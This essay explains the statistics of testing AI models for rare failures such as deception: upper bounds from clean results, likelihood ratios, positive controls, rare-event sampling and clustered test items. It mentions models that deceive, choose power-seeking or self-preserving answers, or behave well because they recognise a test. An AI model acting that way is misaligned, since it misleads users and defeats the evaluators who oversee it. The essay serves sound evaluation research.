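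In physics, better measurement makes a theory's test harder to pass, because the theory usually predicts a number and a more precise experiment allows less deviation from it. *Theory Confirmation in Psychology* (Swoyer and Monson, 1975) illustrates the contrast with psychology using two made-up theories about prune juice. One predicts that mothers who drink a lot of it have a larger share of sons, and the other that the share is 25 points larger. In a huge study, any excess of sons, however small, confirms the first theory, while the second survives only if the excess is very close to 25 points. In Meehl's (1990) restatement, a significant result counts against a theory in physics but supports one in psychology.

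Two AI models with different training almost certainly deceive at slightly different rates, so a large enough test will find a difference between nearly any pair. Rejecting the idea that they are exactly alike is a little like the experiment in Trott's *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, which establishes that anvils break more glasses than feathers do. Suppose the developer credits a new method of honesty training for a lower rate of deception. Even if the method did nothing, the many other changes between the two models would still have lowered the rate about half the time.

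The philosopher Herbert Keuth objected that nobody can give a particular hypothesis a probability of 1/2 in this way. Swoyer and Monson seem right to reply that Meehl's figure is a long-run frequency over many theories and that Keuth confused the theory with the hypothesis derived from it.

I think the main objection is that a prediction about direction is a hard test whenever the opposite result is a real possibility. A commenter makes this point below Gelman (2026), *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .*, a blog post that praises Meehl for identifying the problem but finds little of a solution in his paper. The objection applies to AI because newer models don't always behave better, as OpenAI conceded about GPT-5.6. A developer who predicts that her next model will deceive less therefore runs a real risk of being wrong.

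Orben and Lakens (2020) point out in *Crud (Re)Defined* that researchers often misuse Meehl's premise that everything correlates with everything else to dismiss small but significant effects. Meehl also concedes that his argument is somewhat less convincing for true experiments, in which researchers assign people to groups at random. Broers (2021) reports that Meehl still expected the null hypothesis to be false there, so that a non-significant result ultimately meant the test had too little power. The developer could get closer to an experiment by training several copies of one model with the honesty method and several without it. She could also follow Swoyer and Monson's advice and predict a range, for example that the method will cut the deception rate by between a half and three quarters, so that a large test could count heavily against her claim.

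### Two audits of claims to be better

Two papers from 2026 check how well published scores support the comparative claims that developers and researchers often make. Chandrahas reanalysed a table of nine older language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. The scores ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and the more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely it is that at least one will be significant by chance. To account for this, Chandrahas used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match.

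After the correction, 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points, Llama 3 70B led Nemotron-4 340B by 1.0, and GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 1.3. All three gaps had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. A gap of 1.5 points elsewhere in the table was significant.

The three verdicts depend on the correction. Taken alone, each gap would have a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Someone who had planned only to compare the top two models could call Claude's lead significant, but someone ranking all nine could not. The three pairs are not ties either, since a 90% interval for Claude's lead would run from about 0.2 to 1.4 points. Chandrahas had only the models' total scores and so had to treat their answers as unrelated. With the marks for each question, a paired test would probably have found more of the gaps significant.

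Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, looked at what "state of the art" implies beyond the best average score. Oh took up to 20 leading models from each of ten public leaderboards, compared every pair, and called a comparison fragile if the winner failed any of three checks:

- **Size.** The average lead, divided by how much the lead varies from task to task, should exceed 0.2.
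- **Consistency.** The winner should do better on more than 60% of tasks.
- **Stability.** It should take the removal of more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the ranking.

Between 39% and 75% of comparisons were fragile, depending on the leaderboard. The rate was lowest for the MMLU leaderboard, where the top model led by 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1, and highest for a leaderboard of forecasting models. Across all ten leaderboards, slightly more than half the comparisons failed at least one check. On the MMLU leaderboard, comparisons among the top ten models were fragile most often, and using all 57 subjects instead of 7 made little difference. Oh attributes this to differences between the subjects rather than to having too few of them.

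The thresholds are conventions, and failing one check doesn't make a ranking wrong. Oh also writes that fragility stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with the most lenient thresholds. That can't be right, because four of the leaderboards are already below 50% at the standard thresholds. The results still support a more modest but useful finding, that a model with a higher average often does worse on many tasks.

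Oh's checks suit average scores on whole tasks but would mislead if applied to rare failures one scenario at a time. In the invented test, the new model does better on 4 scenarios and ties on 496, so it "wins" 0.8% of them, and removing those 4 erases its lead. It would fail all three checks. The same would happen if the new model had 0 failures in 10,000 scenarios and the old model had 80, even though the difference would then be clear.

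### Would the test have found the deception?

Meehl worried that a theory can pass a test that it would probably have passed even if it were false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence around the same worry. Her minimal principle is that nobody has evidence for a claim if little or nothing has been done that would have found it flawed (Mayo, 2024). She also requires that the claim pass a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there were one. The test's severity is the probability that it would have done so. In Mayo (2004), a test gives a good indication that an error is absent if it would very probably have detected the error and did not.

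When a test has not rejected the null hypothesis, *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* gives the severity against a particular alternative as:

severity = P(d(X) > d(x₀); μ = μ₁)

Here d(x₀) is how far the actual data depart from the null hypothesis, d(X) is how far they would depart in a repeat of the test, and μ₁ is the true value if the alternative holds. Severity is how often the developer would have seen a bigger departure than she did if μ₁ were the true value. One possible claim is that the old model is less than one point worse than the new. If the old model deceived in 1% of scenarios and the new one in none, the old model would have more than four failures in about 56% of repeats, so this claim has passed only a weak test. The claim that the gap is under two points has passed a much more severe test, with a severity of about 97%.

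By the same reasoning, the new model's clean record is good evidence against a deception rate of 1% but poor evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, because a model that deceived that rarely would probably still have passed all 500 scenarios. Severity also depends on what the judge can recognise. If the judge can't recognise a certain kind of lie, the test has no chance of exposing it, however many scenarios it includes.

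The severity of a test also depends on what else the developer tried. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, notes that cherry-picking and testing many hypotheses lead researchers to infer effects that aren't there. If a developer compares two identical models on ten unrelated traits at the 5% level, she has up to a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference that she could report in the system card.

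Many Bayesian statisticians, who treat evidence as a reason to revise the probability of a hypothesis, object to this approach because they think only the observed data should count, not results that could have occurred but didn't. Suppose two developers both end up with 0 and 4 failures in 500. One had planned to use 500 scenarios from the start. The other checked her results after every 50 and would have stopped to announce an improvement as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05. The answers have the same likelihood under any pair of deception rates, so these Bayesians consider the evidence the same in both cases. Mayo disagrees because the second developer's procedure was more likely to lead to a false announcement.

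The disagreement is real, but it affects how to read a system card less than one might expect. If the second developer had run the test five times and published only the best run, a Bayesian would object too, because the published run would not be all the data. On either view, a reader needs to know how many comparisons and runs the developer made, including any she did not publish.

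## How low a failure rate can be claimed when no failures are seen

The new model's 500 clean answers limit how often it could plausibly deceive in scenarios like the ones tested, though they can't establish that it never deceives. Statisticians call this limit an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. The calculations below again treat the answers as independent, which makes the bound look tighter than it is.

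### The bound for a clean result

If the model deceives at a rate p, each answer is honest with probability 1 − p, and the probability that all n answers are honest is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 answers, this gives 0.597%, or about 0.6%. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

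The developer's result can't rule out a rate of 0.6%, which would mean about 6,000 deceptions in a million conversations of the kind tested. That figure is a worst case, not an estimate. The true rate could be zero, so a critic who says the model deceives thousands of users is also claiming more than the data allow.

As with a confidence interval, the "95%" describes how reliably the method gives a correct bound. The chance that the rate is below 0.6% also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test. Readers should also check whether a published bound is one-sided, like this one, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at each end and extends to 0.74% for the same 500 answers.

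The table shows how many answers a developer needs for lower bounds.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean answers needed, 95% confidence | Clean answers needed, 99% confidence | Answers needed if exactly one is a failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | about 470,000 |
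| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | about 4.7 million |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more answers, but showing that a failure rate is very low takes a great many. A company that has 100,000 such conversations a month and wants at most one deception a month needs a bound of 1 in 100,000. To get that bound from testing alone, it would have to collect and judge as many clean answers as its users would see in three months.

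The last column applies only if the developer chose the larger sample size before testing, because extending the test after a failure gives her a second chance to pass.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

An upper bound shows which failure rates the data rule out, but a developer may also want to know how much a clean result should change her mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out with likelihood ratios. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) Kaur uses a bound from 1983 to calculate, before anyone runs a test, the strongest evidence that a clean result could provide. The paper is a single-author preprint, and she describes its mathematics as elementary.

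Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at an elevated rate, p_u, or at an acceptable rate, p_s. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

To update her beliefs, the developer multiplies the odds that the model has the elevated rate by this ratio. The likelihood under the elevated rate is in the numerator, so a ratio near 0 greatly lowers those odds, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

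Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark. If the elevated rate is 0.001 and the acceptable rate is 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77. A developer who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should, after 520 clean answers, lower the probability of the elevated rate only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

But the result depends on which rates she compares. If the acceptable rate is zero, the ratio is 0.999^520, or 0.59, and the probability of the elevated rate falls to 37%. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%. The model and its answers are the same in all three cases. Kaur chose a factor of two because developers often claim to have halved a failure rate. But the invented developer writes that her model "does not deceive", which is a claim that the rate is closer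 to zero.

Kaur calls the most that one result can shift the odds, within a given testing budget, the test's **evidential ceiling**. Relabelling or averaging the same marks in a new way can't raise it. A more sensitive judge can, because a judge who catches more failures is measuring a higher rate. To find the sample she needs, the developer picks a threshold τ that the likelihood ratio must not exceed and solves for n:

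n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

Suppose she can afford 100,000 answers and only wants to halve the odds, so that τ is 0.5. If the elevated rate is twice the acceptable one, she can do this for elevated rates above roughly 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, Kaur argues, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. (If the acceptable rate is zero, the limit is half as high, at about 0.7 in 100,000.)

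The threshold comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Releasing is the better choice if the odds after the test are no more than 1/L. Since those odds are O multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the threshold is:

τ = 1 / (L × O)

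If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. If the acceptable rate is again half the elevated rate, the developer needs 915 clean answers when the elevated rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

The number of answers needed depends heavily on the prior odds. If the developer had put the odds that her model was acceptable at ten to one, 4,602 answers would be enough for the 1 in 1,000 case. At a hundred to one, τ is 1 and she doesn't need a test. This is correct as decision theory, but the people who are most confident in a model are often the ones who want to release it, so someone else should probably set the odds. The rule also counts accepting a model that fails once in 1,000 answers as a serious mistake and accepting one that fails once in 2,000 as fine, although the second does half as much harm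 as the first if each failure is equally bad.

Bounding one model's failure rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. Kaur calculates that about 3,679 prompts per model are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, while 299 answers with no failures are enough to bound a single model's rate at 1%. The hypothetical developer's data don't show a significant improvement over the old model, but they support a claim that the new one deceives in fewer than 1 in 100 such scenarios.

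### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. If the judge finds exactly one failure in n answers, the likelihood ratio is:

(p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

With 520 prompts and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, one failure would multiply the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54, while a clean result would divide them by only 1.30. If the elevated rate is kept at twice the other, the two results carry equal weight when it is about 0.00133, or 1 in 750. A failure is stronger evidence below that point, because it is unlikely at either rate, and a clean result is stronger above it. With 500 answers, the two are equal at about 1 in 720.

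Kaur's example of a clean result that outweighs a failure is easy to misread, because both results are evidence for the lower rate. At an elevated rate of 1%, she writes, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. A model with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times, so a single failure also favors the lower rate. As Kaur notes, one failure becomes evidence for the lower rate once the elevated rate exceeds twice the crossing rate, or about 1 in 375. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that supports the elevated rate only when that rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

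When the acceptable rate is zero, a single failure always outweighs a clean result, provided that the judge didn't make a mistake.

### Better tests and positive controls

Kaur disagrees with people who conclude from such numbers that safety testing is close to worthless. Benchmarks need large samples because a fixed list of prompts rarely gets even an unsafe model to fail. A tester who adapts to the model's answers may do much better. Suppose one such attempt, which Kaur calls a campaign, draws out deception from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A benchmark on which unsafe models fail 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones fail 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean answers to reach the same ratio. Two clean campaigns lower the ratio to about 0.012.

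A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough. If the campaign also draws deception from 85% of acceptable models, the ratio for one clean campaign is only 0.67, and five clean campaigns are needed to roughly match one from the better procedure. (Kaur made up these rates for illustration.) Testers also have to count trials properly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has completed only one trial.

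Kaur proposes getting the 90% from a **positive control**, a model known to have the property. Testers put it through the same procedure and record how often the procedure detects the property. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Without that rate, readers can't judge how strongly a clean result suggests that a model lacks the property.

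The hypothetical developer could train a copy of her model to lie about unfinished work and give it the same 500 scenarios. Suppose people read all its answers and find 200 lies, of which the judge marked 150, so the judge catches about three quarters of such lies. Her upper bound of 0.6% applies only to deception that the judge would mark, so the bound on all deception of this kind is 0.6% divided by 0.75, or about 0.8%. If the judge caught only half of the lies, the bound would be 1.2%.

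A few runs on the control give only a rough estimate of how often a campaign catches it. If nine runs out of ten catch it, the 95% confidence interval for that rate goes from about 56% to nearly 100%. If the true rate is 56%, and campaigns still flag acceptable models 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a clean campaign is 0.49 instead of 0.11. A tester who wants to rely on one or two campaigns therefore has to run many more on the control. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to measure, because someone must first know that a model is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for that rate, which errs on the side of caution.

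The control must also resemble the model that people are worried about. A copy trained to lie at every opportunity is easy to catch, and a test that catches it could still miss a model that lies once in 1,000 answers, or one that behaves well because it recognises the test.

### Using evidence from before the test

Engineers who test self-driving cars have the same problem. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation calculated that a company would have to drive a self-driving car 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. This is another application of the rule of three. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) examine how far evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the required distance.

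Bayesian statistics can combine the two, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one, and its shape has a large effect on the answer when a test finds no failures. Zhao and colleagues ask the engineer only for a target failure rate, ε, her confidence, θ, that the car already meets it, and the lowest rate that is physically credible. Many priors fit these statements. Zhao and colleagues prove which one leads to the least confidence in the final claim and use it, so the method is called **conservative Bayesian inference**.

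For a clean record, the least favourable prior allows only two rates, the target itself and one barely worse than the claimed bound p. The confidence that the true rate is below p is then:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

An engineer who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If she starts out only 10% confident, she needs 476 million, well above RAND's figure.

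Suppose the invented developer's target is 1 deception in 100,000 scenarios and she wants to claim fewer than 1 in 1,000. If she is 90% confident before testing that the model meets the target, she needs about 750 clean answers instead of 2,995. Her 500 clean answers bring her confidence in the claim to about 94%, most of which she had before the test. If she starts with only 10% confidence in the target, she needs about 5,200 clean answers, and her 500 bring her confidence in the claim to only 15%.

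The data enter this formula through the same likelihood ratio as in Kaur's method. Zhao and colleagues add a reason for comparing just two rates, which is that no other prior that fits the engineer's statements would give less confidence.

The method can't support a claim of any rate below the target, however long the car drives without a failure, because the engineer has given no grounds for believing in a lower rate. It also requires much more driving after a failure. To claim a rate of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles after one fatality, an engineer with 90% prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles, while a Bayesian who began by treating all rates as equally plausible would need 1.15 billion. The engineer needs more because she has to allow for the possibility that her confidence rested on the car being almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever have a fatal accident, so one fatality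 would remove most of that confidence.

The difficult part is justifying the 90%. For a car, the justification might be a simple backup system that stops the vehicle safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Even so, Zhao and colleagues describe supporting strong enough prior beliefs as an unsolved problem. It seems even harder for developers of language models, since it is hard to think of a similarly simple component that would stop a model from deceiving people. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, which a developer can't assume if she retrains her model.

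### Searching where failures are likely

Other methods make failures easier to find, then adjust the estimated failure rate to correct for this. These methods are new, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three fairly small models on arithmetic word problems. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine templates by varying the names and numbers, and took a majority vote over several attempts at each problem. The errors were very unevenly spread. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

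The method draws a batch of problems, notes which slot values appear in the failures and makes those values more common in the next batch. After ten rounds, most of the sampled problems are of the kinds the model tends to fail. To estimate the failure rate across all the problems, the method gives less weight to failures on problems it favoured. If a problem was 50 times as likely to be drawn as it would be under ordinary random sampling, a failure on it counts as 1/50 of a failure. The method also keeps some ordinary random sampling so that every problem can still be drawn.

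In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this took 156 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach an equally precise estimate. For every other pair of model and template, the reduction was about 17-fold or less, and there was almost no reduction where failures were common or scattered. Most of the models that Kim and colleagues could measure precisely had error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which is higher than the 1 in 100,000 implied by the "99.999%" reliability in the paper's title.

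The method also needs some failures to adjust its sampling, so a batch with none leaves the sampling unchanged. Where a model made no errors, Kim and colleagues used the exact zero-failure bound instead, which was 5.3 in a million at 99% confidence (two-sided). The invented developer has no failures from her new model to use. She could check whether the old model's four deceptive answers have something in common and write more scenarios like them, but the new model may fail in different kinds of scenarios.

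In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) study a single prompt instead. They start many answers to it at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its share of the total probability.

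Suppose that 2 of 100 partial answers, with a combined weight of 0.02, look likely to become lies. Liu and colleagues' procedure might replace them with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004, and keep 50 of the rest with a total weight of 0.98. The model then continues each copy separately. If five of the copies end in a lie and nothing else does, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the partial answers are grouped. A poor grouping still makes it noisy, so the method depends on identifying early which answers are likely to fail. They do this with signals from inside the model, which outside testers often can't see. They also need a score that shows whether a finished answer contains the failure. Each result applies to only one prompt, so a developer who wanted to learn about 500 scenarios would have to repeat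 the procedure for each.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A single honest answer shows little about how likely the model was to deceive in that scenario. If the model would deceive in 1 of every 100 attempts at one scenario and 1 of every million at another, running each once will usually produce two honest answers, and the difference won't be visible. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for each query and uses the highest values to predict what will happen with many more queries.

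Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose the invented developer measures these probabilities and finds that 1 scenario in 50 has at least a 0.1% chance of drawing out a deceptive answer, and 1 in 500 has at least a 1% chance. A line through those two points implies that −ln p shrinks by a third each time the number of scenarios grows tenfold. The worst of 5,000 scenarios would then have about a 4.6% chance, and the worst of 50,000 about 13%. She would have this warning even though the judge had found no deception in her test.

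Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and some of the misses were large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, the answers a model chooses from a list may not match what it does in open-ended work.

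Small risks also accumulate over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing out a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The probability of one exact sentence is easy to measure, because a model's software can calculate it. Deception can take many forms, so the developer would probably have to estimate its probability by running each scenario hundreds of times. If none of those runs produced a deceptive answer, she would have no scores to extrapolate from and would have to rely on the zero-failure bound again.

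The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, and they assume that later queries are of the same kind. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that such forecasts can be badly wrong on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic in a collection of real conversations and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

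The line may fail because the highest scores stop following it, or because the test contains none of the requests that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Unusually effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 prompts, representing real use, has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

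Their remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large set standing in for real use, then trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting from one to the other. On new passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, with a gentler version of the training, it fell by a factor of only 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training also needs as many prompts as the model would receive in the use being forecast.

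Without a safeguard, this kind of training can also make the model riskier. When Schwarzer and Niekum left the safeguard out of one run, the forecasts became much more accurate, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They also point out that if a model's behaviour on common requests carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based on the common requests can work.

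## From the test questions to other questions and to real use

The 0.6% bound on the new model's deception rate assumes that its 500 answers are independent draws from the situations the developer cares about. But her staff wrote the scenarios in families of ten, and nobody has checked how closely they resemble what users ask. Correcting for the families mostly takes arithmetic, but applying the result to real use requires assumptions that further testing on the same scenarios can't confirm.

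### The items and what they stand for

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) compares two titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. One reports that a brain region reacts more to three listed words, including "chair" and "house", than to three others, including "run" and "pay". The other reports that the region reacts more to nouns in general than to verbs. The same data could be behind both titles. Most researchers would prefer the second, because few people care about the word "chair" for its own sake. That title is only justified if the difference would also appear with other nouns and verbs, and a calculation that ignores the variation between words can't show this. Psycholinguists call the mistake of generalizing from such a calculation the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

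Westfall and his co-authors reanalysed several brain-imaging datasets with a statistical model that lets the response vary from one stimulus to the next. In most of the datasets, the standard analysis had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%. In their simulations, the inflation was worst with many participants and few stimuli.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, which applies this distinction to AI tests. The report calls a model's performance on a fixed set of questions its **benchmark accuracy**, and its performance on all potential questions similar to those its **generalized accuracy**. The invented model likewise has one deception rate on the 500 scenarios and another on all the scenarios the staff might have written in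 the same way. If the developer ran each scenario a thousand times, she would know the first rate almost exactly but would still be unsure of the second.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. For n independent questions, each answered K times:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between repeated answers / K) / n

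Asking each question K times shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by K. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

Keller and colleagues estimated generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. A simple model of this type is:

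log[p / (1 − p)] = a + u

Here p is the probability that an AI model answers a particular question correctly, a is the model's general ability and u is an adjustment for the question, which is negative if the question is hard. The method treats the adjustments as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. The width shows how much other questions of the same kind might differ in difficulty, just as Yarkoni's adjustments for people allowed for participants he hadn't tested.

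The report applies the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar estimates of each model's accuracy but different confidence intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the usual calculation gave intervals much wider than necessary, because it treats the questions as randomly chosen when they are fixed. The same calculation is valid for generalized accuracy. Averaging several answers to each question narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and the mixed model narrowed them further but required more assumptions.

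Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore correctly claim that her model beats a rival on GPQA-Diamond without having good evidence that it is better at questions of that kind in general.

The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is for the AI models, and these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. This is a warning for the invented developer, whose staff wrote scenarios in which they thought a false answer would be convenient. The situations that tempt a person to lie may differ from those that lead a model to lie. She also can't fit the mixed model to her new model's answers alone, because with no failures the best-fitting value of a is infinite. She would have to add prior assumptions about a.

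### Ten variants of one template

Questions that share a source tend to succeed or fail together. If the model lies about an unfinished job for a florist, it will probably lie about one for a plumber too. Miller recommends a method from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, which allows for this. (A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between samples. A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the score.) The formula is:

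SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, where sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores and s̄ is the average score. If scores in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises.

For the old model's 4 failures in 500, the ordinary standard error is 0.40 percentage points. If all four came from variants of one template, the clustered standard error would be 0.79. If they came from four different templates, it would be 0.38, so clustering would make almost no difference.

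Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. By that measure, DROP gave about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions would. The clustered standard error was nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into many languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

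Neither formula works for the new model. Every score equals the average, so both standard errors are zero and the confidence interval shrinks to a single point at zero deception. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticize this behaviour in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual intervals for large samples.) They simulated tests with up to 100 questions and measured each type of interval's coverage, which is how often it contained the true value. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals had only 92.5% coverage. When the questions came in groups, the clustered intervals also had too little coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

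For a clean result, a quick correction uses the **design effect**, which comes from survey sampling:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same template. If ρ is 0, a failure on one variant gives no information about the others. If ρ is 1, all variants of a template get the same mark. Dividing the number of scenarios by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 500 scenarios give about as much information as 91 independent ones. Using 91 in the zero-failure formula raises the upper bound from 0.6% to about 3.2%.

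Kaur calls this approximate substitution a heuristic because the design effect measures how clustering changes the variance of a score, not the probability of seeing no failures. She recommends a **beta-binomial model**, the kind that Bowyer and colleagues use for grouped questions. It draws each template's deception rate from a beta distribution and treats the variants of a template as independent given that rate.

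When the correlation is 0.5, the model has a convenient form. If the overall deception rate is p, the first variant of a template fails with probability p. If it passes, the second fails with probability p/2, and if that passes too, the third fails with probability p/3, and so on down to p/10. The probability of a clean result on all 50 templates is therefore:

[(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/10)]⁵⁰

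This equals 5% when p is about 2.0%, so the quick correction was too pessimistic in this case. The table compares the two methods.

| Correlation within a template | Effective sample size | Upper bound by substitution | Upper bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 263 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The developer can't tell which row applies from her new model's answers, because 500 identical marks contain no information about correlation. She could estimate the correlation from the old model's four failures. The estimate would be about 0.33 if all four came from one template, and about zero if they came from four templates. But an estimate from four failures is very rough, and the new model may have a different correlation.

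*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this correlation on two real benchmarks. On GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, the correlation within a template was about 0.74 for one small maths model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was below 0.04. Both figures are for correct answers, and correlations for deception could be quite different. Still, the invented test is more like GSM-Symbolic than SWE-bench Verified, and a correlation of 0.74 would put the developer's bound at about 3.2% in the beta-binomial model.

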